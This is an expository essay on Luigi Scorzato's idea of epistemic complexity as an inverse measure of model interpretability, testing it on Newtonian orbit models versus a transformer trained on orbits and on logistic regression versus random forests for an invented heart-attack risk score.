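# Epistemic Complexity and the Interpretability of Models

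## Epistemic complexity and its tie to interpretability

In machine learning, a model's interpretability is roughly the extent to which people can understand why it gives the answers it does. Deep neural networks, the models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, are the standard example of models that people understand poorly. Such a network consists of many layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Engineers and philosophers call these networks black boxes, even though anyone with a network's file can print every weight and redo every multiplication.

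According to Luigi Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024), neural networks are called black boxes because people cannot tell which details matter for their predictions, even though they can inspect all of them. Scorzato argues that any model, whether a scientific theory or a network, is more interpretable when its predictions can be reproduced from fewer and shorter assumptions. He calls the length of the shortest statement of those assumptions the model's epistemic complexity, and he treats interpretability as the inverse of that length. If he is right, a black box is hard for anyone to interpret, however skilled they are.

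### Models, parameters and assumptions

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes how a machine-learning model is developed. Developers start with a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x might be a photograph and y the correct label, "cat" or "dog". They want a function F that maps a new x to the correct y. The model computes such a function, which depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until F's errors on the data are as small as the procedure can make them. The developers usually hold back part of the data as a test set to check whether F also works on examples not used in training.

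Scorzato compares four kinds of model. A traditional scientific model, such as Newtonian mechanics or the classification of stars, rests on defined, measurable features and on established background science. Logistic regression multiplies each measured feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees, each trained on a random portion of the data. In all three, people choose and name the features beforehand. A deep neural network does not require this step, because it receives raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and training determines which features count.

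Scorzato defines a model's assumptions as everything a person would have to state to reproduce its predictions and compare them with measurements. For a traditional model, these include logic and mathematics, the relevant physics or chemistry, a description of the measuring devices, the limits within which the model applies, and the values of its parameters. He normally excludes the data used to set the parameters, but allows them where they make the statement shorter.

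A neural network relies on very little background science, but its architecture and domain of training are not enough to determine what it will predict, even statistically. Researchers have looked hard for a simple set of rules that would make the outcome of training independent of further details, such as the initial weights, but as of 2024 Scorzato knew of none. Until someone finds such rules, the list of the network's assumptions has to include those details as well.

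### Why data cannot choose the model

It may seem strange to care about the length of a list when one could simply ask which model fits the facts. The trouble is that too many do. Suppose that three measurements give y = 0 at x = 0, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 2 at x = 2. The line y = x fits them exactly. So does every curve of the form

y = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the number k, because the added term vanishes at all three points. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6k. Anyone who would like the next value to be 100 need only set k = 97/6, and the data so far will not contradict them.

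Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. More measurements do not help, since a longer product of the same sort can be made to equal zero at any finite number of points. Allowing for measurement errors does not help either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* points out, errors explain why scientists distrust a bumpy curve that passes through every point, but not why they pick the straight one from the infinitely many curves that pass close to the points. Large neural networks illustrate the problem. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of network can approximate practically any function, so one could add the desired prediction to the data and be sure that some setting of the weights reproduces both.

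Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers accepting a model once it has correctly predicted something sufficiently improbable by chance, but no single threshold of improbability works. The threshold would have to be well below one in ten billion to exclude every crazy theory that makes a lucky guess, but about one in three to admit many choices that scientists regard as beyond dispute, especially in fields where striking predictions are rare. The same difficulty arises in the laboratory, where a scientist can rescue almost any theory by supposing that a faulty instrument produced the conflicting result.

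Scientists still choose between theories, so they must be using something besides the evidence. Newton and Einstein both said it was simplicity, and Scorzato agrees. But Francis Crick thought Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler theory, was dangerous in biology. Even people who accept the rule may disagree about which theory is simpler. Galileo thought circular orbits were simpler than ellipses, while Kepler thought his ellipses were simpler because he needed far fewer of them than circles. Scorzato holds that a measure of simplicity, if properly defined, accounts for the choices on which scientists broadly agree. He does not claim that simple theories are more likely to be true.

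Scorzato pairs epistemic complexity with a cautious rule for choosing between models. Model A is better than model B if A is simpler or more accurate, and no worse in the other respect. The rule therefore does not rule out a complex model that predicts what no simpler one can. Most neural networks have no simpler rival that can do the same work, so Scorzato does not want to dismiss them for their complexity.

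### The definition

Counting assumptions is harder than it sounds, because the count depends on the notation. A circle of radius a has the equation x² + y² = a² in ordinary coordinates and r = a in polar ones. The extreme case is a trick that Scorzato writes as Ξ = 0. Let the symbol Ξ stand for all the hypotheses of a theory at once, arranged so that they hold exactly when Ξ is zero, and any theory whatever shrinks to a single short equation. His definition, in the version of 2025, is meant to stop this:

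C(M) = min { length[P(M′)] : M′ ≡ M }

C(M) is the epistemic complexity of the model M, which he treats as a bundle of three things. P is the set of the model's assumptions, and R is the set of results that follow logically from P. B is a set of basic quantities that the model's users take to be directly measurable, each with a stated precision, and from which they can define everything else they measure. length[P(M′)] is the number of symbols needed to write out the assumptions in a formulation M′. The sign ≡ means that M′ is an equivalent formulation of M, and "min" means the smallest length among all such formulations, in any language.

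The argument depends on what "equivalent" means. Two formulations are equivalent if translating between them neither adds nor removes theorems, and if everything measurable before the translation remains measurable after it, with the same precision and outcome. Scorzato illustrates the second condition with the length of his foot. If he replaced the modern standard of length with his foot, the logic of physics would stay the same, but the measurements would be worse, so the result would count as a different model. He argues that the trick with Ξ fails the same condition because, in general, nobody can measure Ξ directly.

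Epistemic complexity descends from Kolmogorov complexity in information theory, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million digits without any pattern has to write them all out. The length depends on the programming language, but between any two languages it differs by at most a constant c, which depends on the languages and not on the string. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but it matters when choosing between theories, because the assumptions of a theory are short and one can always design a language in which a favourite theory is a single built-in command. Scorzato minimises over all languages instead of fixing one from outside, and relies on the condition on measurement to exclude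 languages designed in this way.

Scorzato also avoids an old objection to measuring a theory by how far it compresses the data. The law that a coin lands heads half the time does not shorten a record of a thousand tosses, so by that measure it would, absurdly, count as very complex. Scorzato instead measures the length of a model's assumptions. Where the model predicts only probabilities, he requires the assumptions to yield those probabilities and not the individual outcomes, so the coin law counts as short. As with Kolmogorov complexity, no algorithm can find the shortest formulation in general. Any known formulation gives an upper limit on C(M), and a shorter one would lower it.

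Counting adjustable parameters is a more familiar way to penalise complexity in statistics. For a model with k parameters fitted to n data points, Akaike's criterion is 2k − 2 ln L and Schwarz's is k ln n − 2 ln L, where L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. Both criteria set how much the fit must improve to justify an extra parameter. Scorzato objects that this trade-off is arbitrary, which is why his own rule of choice has none. He also objects that counting parameters makes sense only among models written in the same parameters. It cannot compare Newton's physics with a theory built on entirely different concepts, or with a conspiracy theory that has no parameters but a great many special assumptions.

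Counting parameters can mislead even within statistics. The family of curves y = a sin bx has only two parameters, like the family of straight lines, but with a large enough b it can fit an enormous variety of data. This flexibility comes from the digits of b. Scorzato's measure includes those digits because a parameter's value is among the assumptions, so a b that must be stated to two hundred places adds two hundred characters to their length.

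Scorzato estimates that the specific assumptions of a traditional scientific model take about 10 to 1,000 characters to state. The model also relies on perhaps ten others from background science, which brings the total to between 100 and 10,000 characters, or at most about four printed pages. These are orders of magnitude, not counts from any particular theory, and they may be too low if the mathematics and the workings of the instruments must also be written out. But even a large error would not change the comparison with neural networks. Scorzato says modern networks typically have billions of parameters. At one character each, a billion parameters would take up 100,000 times the top of his range. That length is only an upper limit, because a shorter statement of the network might exist, though he says that finding one would be a significant achievement.

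### The argument

The link to interpretability takes only a few lines in Scorzato's text. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Interpretability is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision.
2. A decision, in this context, is a prediction of the model, and the causes of all its predictions are the full set of its assumptions. Anything less would be an incomplete cause, and anything more would be superfluous.
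3. These assumptions have a shortest statement, and its length, C(M), is a property of the model. It depends neither on the choice of language nor on who is reading.
4. Therefore no reader's skill can reduce it, and interpretability, as the inverse of C(M), is the same for everyone.

Scorzato takes the definition in step 1 from the computer scientist Tim Miller, and the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) quotes it in the same form. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the word "observer" instead and credits the definition to Biran and Cotton. The change matters little, since interpretability is a relation between somebody who understands and something to be understood on either wording.

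By step 3 the argument no longer mentions the person who understands, only the cause and its length. To get there, it needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody can understand the causes of a model's predictions without taking in a complete statement of its assumptions. This is plausible, and if we grant it, C(M) is the minimum that every reader has to get through. But readers who get through it may not all understand the causes equally well. If a physicist and a schoolchild read the same two pages of general relativity, the theory is more interpretable to the physicist on Miller's definition, but equally interpretable to both on Scorzato's.

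Given the extra premise, it follows that a model has some difficulty that no human can remove, whatever their language and skills. Scorzato also concludes that interpretability itself does not depend on individual skill, but this is true only because he has chosen to use the word for the part of the difficulty that does not vary. He is entitled to do so, and he says openly that he wants a concept free of "the vague notion of 'understanding'". But one cannot then cite Miller's definition as support for the result.

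His own estimate shows where skill might still matter. Most of the 100 to 10,000 characters belong to background science, which a trained physicist already knows. She may have only a few hundred characters left to learn, while the schoolchild has to learn them all. A neural network involves hardly any background science that a reader could know in advance, so training in physics or any other field would save much less learning. If this is right, the contrast between theories and networks is even sharper for experts than for novices, but for a reason that C(M) alone does not measure.

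Other writers include the observer in their definitions. Räz accepts that interpretability has a psychological side that varies with the audience, but rejects the view that it is purely subjective. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for methods of explaining AI, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, among other things. It also notes that two people may read the same display differently. The philosopher Paul Humphreys similarly defines the opacity of a process relative to a person and a time.

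### Assumptions and computing steps

Step 2 also needs a defence, because "the cause of a decision" could easily mean the chain of operations that leads from the input to the output. Scorzato denies that anyone has to follow this chain. Our best scientific theories often require millions of computer operations to produce a prediction, and leading experts could not reproduce most of these results by hand, but nobody concludes that they don't understand the theory. A few equations determine all the operations, and whoever knows the equations knows the causes. He calls the demand to understand the whole mechanism "an act of desperation", reasonable only for people who do not know which details matter.

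The weights and architecture of a neural network determine all its operations in the same way, and Scorzato can accept this. On his view, the difference is how much has to be stated. A physicist who runs a simulation knows that the result does not depend on the particular stream of random numbers in her code, so she can leave it out of the statement. The owner of a network has no comparable assurance about the initial weights or the training data. Scorzato therefore answers the puzzle of the readable black box by saying that the owner's file contains all the causes, but the owner cannot separate them from everything else in it.

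Miller's survey of the social sciences suggests a different doubt about step 2. He reports that people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes and ask why one thing happened rather than another. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, someone asks why the label isn't "beetle", and the answer is that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. This is a good explanation by ordinary standards, even if the program has a billion parameters, although it gives only an incomplete cause by Scorzato's standard.

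Miller and Scorzato are explaining different things, though. Miller restricts himself to everyday explanations of particular facts and sets general relationships aside. Scorzato wants to know how far one can rely on a model, so he needs the causes of everything it might predict, since a model that is right about one spider may be wrong about the next. Räz classifies explanations by what one explains and what one explains it with. In his terms, the beetle question is about a single output, and Scorzato's is about the whole function F. Someone whose loan application a program has refused may want only an explanation of that one output, for instance the smallest change in their circumstances that would have reversed the decision. Scorzato's measure is of little use to them. He therefore stretches Miller's definition somewhat by extending "a decision" to all possible decisions.

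### Two rival definitions

Scorzato tests his account against other common definitions. Arrieta and colleagues, in a much-cited 2020 survey of explainable AI, count a model as interpretable if it provides an understanding of its mechanisms and predictions, a picture of the rules by which it discriminates, or hints about what could perturb it. Scorzato finds the demand for mechanisms too strong because most of modern science would fail it. But as he quotes the definition, the three conditions are alternatives, so a model could pass on hints alone, which makes the definition, if anything, too weak. His case for keeping the condition about perturbation is stronger, because knowing what can perturb a model means knowing which details matter. A few simple rules are sufficient as assumptions if they guarantee that the model's output is stable; otherwise, more details must be added.

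Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), tried to avoid the word "understand" by calling a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Scorzato objects that whether a method meets this definition depends on which tools the user may use. If she may use any tool, she can predict a network's results perfectly by running an identical copy, so every network is interpretable. Without tools, nearly all of modern science becomes uninterpretable, because nobody can get far in it. He concedes that the definition works in image recognition, where it was introduced, because everyone there assumes that the tool is human eyesight. He keeps the idea that understanding a model means knowing enough to reproduce its results reliably, which leads back to the list of assumptions.

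The dilemma leaves out a third option, which is for an experimenter to fix the tools people may use. Kim and colleagues did something like this in a pilot study, in which people had to assign a new image to the right group. Some worked from all the images, some from a few typical examples, some from typical examples together with odd ones that the typical examples failed to represent, and some from a small set. Nobody had a copy of the algorithm, and the experimenters could record who answered correctly and how fast. One could test a physical theory the same way, giving people a pocket calculator and an hour. The result would be a definite number, but it would depend on the people tested and the aids they were given, and Scorzato set out to remove that dependence.

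## Planetary orbits in Newton's laws and in a trained transformer

Scorzato gives 10 to 1,000 characters as a general estimate of the length of a scientific model's own assumptions, and the solar system is a convenient case for trying it. Newton's model of the solar system is short, and in 2025 a group at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network on simulated orbits, so we can compare two very different models of the same kind of motion.

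### Counting the assumptions

By Newton's second law, a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. By his law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Together the two laws give the acceleration of body i:

a_i = Σ_{j≠i} G·m_j (r_j − r_i) / |r_j − r_i|³

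Here r is position, m is mass, G is the gravitational constant, and the sum runs over all the other bodies. The formula is about forty characters long and applies to any planetary system. Predicting the motions in ours also requires the masses of the Sun and the eight planets, and the position and velocity of each body at some moment. There are 9 masses, and position and velocity have three components each, which adds 54 numbers for a total of 63. G does not add another, because it always multiplies a mass and the nine products can be listed instead. Ten digits give the Earth's distance from the Sun to the nearest hundred metres. At ten digits each, the 63 numbers take up 630 digits, so the whole model is less than 700 characters long.

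That is within Scorzato's range, but nearly all of it is numbers. Each additional body adds seven numbers while the formula stays the same, so a model of 31 bodies, including the larger moons, needs 217 numbers, or 2,170 digits, which still fit on a page. His upper limit therefore suits a theory better than a detailed inventory of one part of the universe.

Scorzato counts the values of parameters, which include the nine masses among the 63 numbers. The starting positions and velocities are also parameters if the model is meant to describe our solar system in particular, but they are input data if the user supplies an observed state and asks what happens next. Scorzato counts input data too, but he requires any two models under comparison to include the same data, so their length does not affect the result. Defining the masses as whatever values best fit the observations would not shorten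 the list, because the observations would then have to be included, and they are much longer than nine numbers.

The rest of the model comes from background science: calculus and geometry, the optics of telescopes, the working of clocks, and the Earth's own motion, since astronomers observe the sky from a moving planet. The model must also exclude speeds close to that of light, where Newton's theory fails. Even with Scorzato's allowance for background science, the total length is at most about 10,000 characters. Many other models also use much of this material, and the parameters they share must agree. For example, the mass of Jupiter that accounts for the motion of its moons must also account for the path of a passing spacecraft. If it did not, physicists would conclude that something in the model was wrong.

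The Standard Model of particle physics, which covers the known elementary particles and the forces between them except gravity, is near the upper end of complexity in traditional science. Scorzato (2016), in *A simple model of scientific progress*, describes it as a rather lengthy Lagrangian, the expression from which physicists derive its equations, with about thirty free parameters that they must measure. Even at ten digits each, the parameters would need only 300 digits, less than half as many as the 63 numbers for the planets. Most of the theory's length comes from the Lagrangian and the mathematics needed to use it. Physicists still regard thirty parameters as a defect, even though the theory, by Scorzato's account, agreed with all the experiments of the time. They don't object to the 63 numbers in the same way, because most of those record where the planets happened to be on a certain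 day.

### Orbits that nobody can compute by hand

Short assumptions can still require long calculations. A single planet moves in an ellipse around its sun, and a person can work out its positions with pen and paper. Nine bodies have no comparably simple formula, so one has to move them all forward in small steps. They form 36 pairs, each with its own attraction. At steps of one day, a person who calculated one pair a minute without a break would need nine days to follow the planets for a year, and about 25,000 years to follow them for a million. Astronomers before the computer used a shortcut, treating each orbit as an ellipse that the other planets slightly disturb, and this worked well for centuries ahead. Forecasts over millions of years require a machine, and they need more than ten digits per number because small errors in the starting values grow.

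Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know all its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that affect whether to believe its result. Whether the long computation is opaque therefore depends on whether its individual steps are relevant. Scorzato thinks they are not, because the equations determine them all. He cites Claus Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021) as reaching similar conclusions about computer simulations.

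Newton's equations determine the true orbits, whereas a program only approximates them. Scorzato lists approximation as a source of error in some traditional models, but not in machine-learning models, because they are already in numerical form. A physicist who knows Newton's laws may still not know whether a time step of one day is short enough for Mercury, which orbits the Sun in 88 days. She can find out by halving the step, running the program again and checking whether the planets end up in the same places. She can leave the step size off the list of assumptions only if they do. On this view, opacity in a simulation is harmless as long as tests of this kind succeed.

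Scorzato also claims agreement with Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005) criticises the idea that understanding something means tracing its causal mechanism. In his account, they hold that experts can often connect a change in a model's assumptions to a change in its results without calculating. Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. A physicist remembers that the escape speed from the Sun is √2 times the speed of a circular orbit, and that both are proportional to the square root of the Sun's mass. She can tell at once that a planet on a circular orbit would now be moving at exactly the escape speed, and would leave. She could not tell where Mercury will be in a million years without calculating.

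The two views are less compatible than Scorzato suggests, because this kind of foresight is a skill that comes with training, whereas epistemic complexity is the same for everyone.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's mechanics. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, and trained it on the positions of planets instead of words. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide, so each position became a pair of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The training data contained 20 billion symbols, and the transformer had 109 million parameters.

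The transformer predicted orbits very well in solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means perfect prediction). For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet stays where it is.

At one character per parameter, the transformer takes up to 109 million characters to state, about 150,000 times as many as the Newtonian model of the solar system. Because the training data came from a simulator, one could instead write down the simulator, the training program and every random choice. A reader could rebuild the network from these, but would be no closer to knowing what it responds to in an orbit. Scorzato's rule of choice favours Newton's laws either way, because they are shorter and, since they generated the data, at least as accurate.

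To find out what the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, training it further on a few examples of a new task. If its predictions rested on Newton's mechanics, it should do well at tasks that depend only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. It did badly on the 100 small tasks of this sort that they made. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

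They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, to its predictions. In five samples of systems, the search returned five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which omits the distance between the bodies. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler method and ran the same search on its predictions. The search found the correct law in all five samples, so it was not the cause of the earlier wrong laws.

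The test may seem unfair because a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The mass, and hence the force, can't be worked out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true force values for each test system, so that only the distance varies. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and obtained F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which weakens with distance but is still the wrong law.

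The five formulas show that the fine-tuned predictions follow no single short law of force. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when the numbers follow no simple law, so we can't conclude from the formulas that the transformer contains a double cosine. A traditional model would be considered a failure if its law changed from one sample to the next, just as it would if Jupiter's mass changed with the instrument.

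The failure to find Newton's law also does not prove that the original transformer has no short description. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from a few geometrical rules, but he would have failed the same test because he did not have the law of gravitation. The simulation left out the attraction between planets, so every planet followed an ellipse, and Kepler's rules would have been enough to predict its path.

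### Newton or Kepler, depending on the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts training as an unrelated symbol, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They used a linear formula to read a planet's coordinates from the published transformer's internal representation of the bins. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Without reliable positions, the network can hardly have reliable distances, let alone a force that depends on them. They concede that the network might store the positions in some more complicated way.

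They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Two are enough in Newton's mechanics, because over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which depends only on the current position. When the network could use only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions the figure fell to about 0.9, but they could now read off the dimensions of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998. They call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

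This is good evidence that design affects what a network computes, but weaker evidence that a network can discover Newton's mechanics. The researchers chose two positions as input because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, and a network can hardly predict accurately from two positions without computing something like the acceleration. All their planets also orbited a sun of the same mass, so there were no masses to infer. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, but Liu and colleagues prefer the Newtonian ones because they speculate that these will do better in situations unlike the training data.

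Liu and colleagues' method also requires knowing what to look for. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a network has learned a concept one already has in mind and discovering a concept in it. Liu and colleagues did verification, and they acknowledge that their networks do not output any law. Reading the force from a network is not enough to replace its weights with Newton's formula in Scorzato's count. One would also have to show that the network's predictions follow the formula throughout the domain where people use it.

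Kepler's model shows that a short description need not involve forces. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary inventor who presents the Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network for predicting the planets. In one version, the machine fits curves directly to the planets' directions in the sky. In another, it derives those directions from a model of where the planets are in space, as Kepler did. Both machines may predict the same observations, but only the second machine's many curves have a common source that could be stated briefly.

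### Getting the law out of a network

Three years before the transformer study, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues obtained Newton's law of gravitation from a graph network (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022). They trained it on 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network represented each body as a point and each possible interaction as a line between two points. One part of the network computed a quantity for each line. Training adjusted this part and one number for each body until the network reproduced the observed accelerations.

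Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computed the interactions. Among more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. The numbers the network had learned for the bodies matched their masses, with an average error of about 9%. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to about 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift after several months. Because it was both simpler and more accurate, the formula made the network obsolete by Scorzato's rule.

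However, the network's design already included much of Newton's mechanics. The network added up the quantities on the lines that met at a body and divided the sum by the body's number, following the second law. It made the effects of two bodies on each other equal and opposite, following the third. Lemos and colleagues also made the network use relative positions and treat all directions alike, and they used logarithms to handle the enormous range of distances. For the search, they supplied the distance between the bodies and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The network and the search still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, and what the masses are.

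Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery depended on these assumptions, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without any. The assumptions do little harm to interpretability. The second law would be on the list of assumptions anyway, and the choices that only guided the search can be dropped once the formula has passed its tests. Crucially, the network can be dropped too. Scorzato recommends using networks to suggest features for simpler models, provided that the features are directly measurable. Distances and masses meet this condition because astronomers can determine them without the network. If only the network could compute them, its weights would still have to be counted.

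Later work has repeated the result by other methods, again with help. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) describes a stepwise search that finds Kepler's third law and then the law of gravitation, but it starts from forces calculated with Newton's second law. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports a test on 308 bodies of the solar system. The method still selected the inverse-square law on 31 bodies held back from training, but its final expression for the energy of the system was assembled from separately recovered pieces. In all these cases the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, so they could recognise it. Nobody has a comparable formula for what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, and one may not exist.

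*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) uses extraction for a different purpose, predicting which planetary systems become unstable. This can already be computed from Newton's laws, with a few hundred characters of assumptions, but the computation is very long. A short equation would let an astronomer predict whether a system will become unstable with little calculation, which is close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by understanding it, though the equation would not make the causes any simpler in Scorzato's sense.

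## A medical risk score by logistic regression and by random forest

Doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from the records of earlier patients, because no law like Newton's predicts heart attacks. Logistic regression and random forests can both turn these records into a risk score, using the same measured features. Logistic regression produces a handful of numbers and a random forest produces hundreds of thousands, so comparing them is a good test of Scorzato's way of counting.

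### From a table of patients to a risk

Take an invented example. A hospital has followed 1,000 patients for ten years. It has measured ten features of each, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and it knows who had a heart attack. In logistic regression, the risk p of a patient with features x₁ to x₁₀ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀x₁₀.

The eleven coefficients β are the model's parameters. A patient with z = −2 has a risk of 12%. If the coefficient for age is 0.05 per year, a patient who is ten years older and otherwise identical has z = −1.5 and a risk of 18%.

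Training chooses the coefficients by maximum likelihood. Any set of coefficients gives a probability for each patient's outcome, p if the patient had a heart attack and 1 − p if not. The likelihood is the product of these 1,000 probabilities, and training looks for the coefficients that maximize it. The likelihood normally has a single peak, so every sound training program reaches the same coefficients, wherever it starts.

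A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In a very small tree, the first question might be whether the patient's blood pressure is above 150. If it isn't, the tree predicts no heart attack. If it is, the next question is whether the patient is over 60, and the tree predicts a heart attack only if the answer is yes. Each question is called a split and each end point a leaf. For a patient of 67 with a blood pressure of 155, this tree predicts a heart attack. Suppose a second tree, which starts with cholesterol, predicts no heart attack, and a third tree predicts a heart attack. The three trees form a small forest, which predicts a heart attack by two votes to one. The share of votes for a heart attack, here two thirds, can serve as a risk score.

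The vote is useful only if the trees differ. Breiman, who developed random forests, describes in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) how the method makes them differ. The program grows each tree on its own sample of patients, drawn from the table with replacement, so each sample includes some patients several times and leaves out about 37%. At each split, the program picks the best question it can make from a few randomly chosen features.

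### Counting the digits

The 11 coefficients take 44 digits, at four digits each. Suppose the forest has 500 trees with 100 splits each. A split needs one digit for the feature and four for the threshold, so the splits take 250,000 digits. The votes of the 101 leaves in each tree add about 50,000 more. The training table has 1,000 rows of 11 entries, or about 44,000 digits.

Scorzato says that a regression's assumptions need not include any of its coefficients, because maximum likelihood determines them all. By his own definition, this can't be right as it stands. Someone who has only the formula and the instruction to maximise the likelihood cannot compute any patient's risk. They also need the data table, just as anyone fitting the planets' masses would need the observations. He notes in a footnote about traditional models that such data are typically longer than the parameters, and in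 this example they are a thousand times longer.

If we count training data, the shortest statement of the regression lists the coefficients and leaves out the table. The shortest statement of the forest consists of the table, the training program and the seed, which are enough to regrow every tree and together are much shorter than the 300,000 digits needed to list the splits and leaves. If the trees stayed the same size, the table would become longer than that list at about 7,000 patients. With 1,000 patients, the forest is about a thousand times as complex as the regression, whereas comparing the parameters suggests nearly seven thousand times. But, as with the transformer trained on orbits, the forest's shortest statement does not show a reader what the model responds to.

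If we don't count training data, a description of the regression doesn't need to include its coefficients, as Scorzato says. But the same rule must apply to every model, so a description of the forest doesn't need to include its splits either, only a paragraph on how to grow the trees and a seed of a few digits. The two models then become almost equally simple, and a deep network might too, if its code and seed could replace its weights in the description.

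His remark does establish that a regression is insensitive to the details of training. Two hospitals that fit a regression to the same table get the same coefficients without having to agree on anything else. To grow identical forests, they would also have to agree on the seed and on the program that generates the random numbers. This is an advantage of regression, but it hardly affects the length of the statement, because a seed is short.

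### When maximum likelihood does not fix the coefficients

Even this advantage depends on the table. If the table lists each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, the likelihood depends only on a combination of the two weight coefficients, so infinitely many pairs fit equally well. All these pairs give the same predictions, so for Scorzato's purposes one can set either coefficient to zero. But a reader can't learn from either coefficient alone how much weight matters, since it could have any value.

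Perfectly separated classes cause more trouble. If every patient with a certain blood marker above 5 had a heart attack and nobody below 5 did, a larger coefficient for the marker would always increase the likelihood, because it would push each patient's p closer to the actual outcome. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, so the coefficient that the program reports depends on when it stops.

Separation becomes more likely as a model gets more features. Breiman mentions the practice of adding products of the original features. With ten features and all their products of up to four factors, the hospital would have 1,001 coefficients for 1,000 patients. Barring coincidences in the measurements, that is enough to separate the patients perfectly, no matter which of them had heart attacks.

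Statisticians deal with this by penalising large coefficients. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses Firth regression as its reference, a penalised method that stays stable even when few patients have the outcome. Another type, ridge regression, shrinks the coefficients towards zero. A penalty generally makes the solution unique again, but the coefficients then depend on the kind of penalty and, if someone has to set it, on its strength. If the program sets the strength by testing it on random portions of the data, the regression depends on a random seed too.

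### Regressions that nobody can read

A doctor can hardly take in a regression with 1,001 coefficients, most of them for products of four factors. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses this sort of case against the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He separates three things people may mean by a transparent model: that a person can hold the whole model in mind and work through a prediction in reasonable time, that each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that we understand how training behaves. Linear models have a clear advantage only in the third. They lose the first kind of transparency when they have too many features, and the second when people process the features heavily before training. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs have an intuitive meaning.

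In an earlier post on the website KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. One would expect a positive coefficient for sugar intake, but if blood glucose is also a feature, training shifts the weight to glucose, a much better predictor. With many correlated features, a feature that ought to raise the risk may even get a negative coefficient.

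Scorzato's measure can accommodate much of this objection. A regression with a million features needs four million digits, about thirteen times as many as the forest's splits and leaves need. He also requires the assumptions to define any feature that is not directly measurable in terms of quantities that are, so heavy processing makes the model longer. But this works only if the coefficients are counted, because otherwise a regression with a million features would need no more digits for them than one with ten.

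The measure does not capture the shift from sugar to glucose. A regression with ten features is equally long whether or not its coefficients match a doctor's expectations. Its causes, in Scorzato's sense, are the causes of the model's predictions, and someone who reads them as causes of diabetes can be mistaken even when the model is very short.

### Why forests come between regressions and networks

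Scorzato places random forests between regressions and deep networks because they share the networks' weakness of depending noticeably on details such as the random choices in training, but use a limited number of well-defined features, as regressions do.

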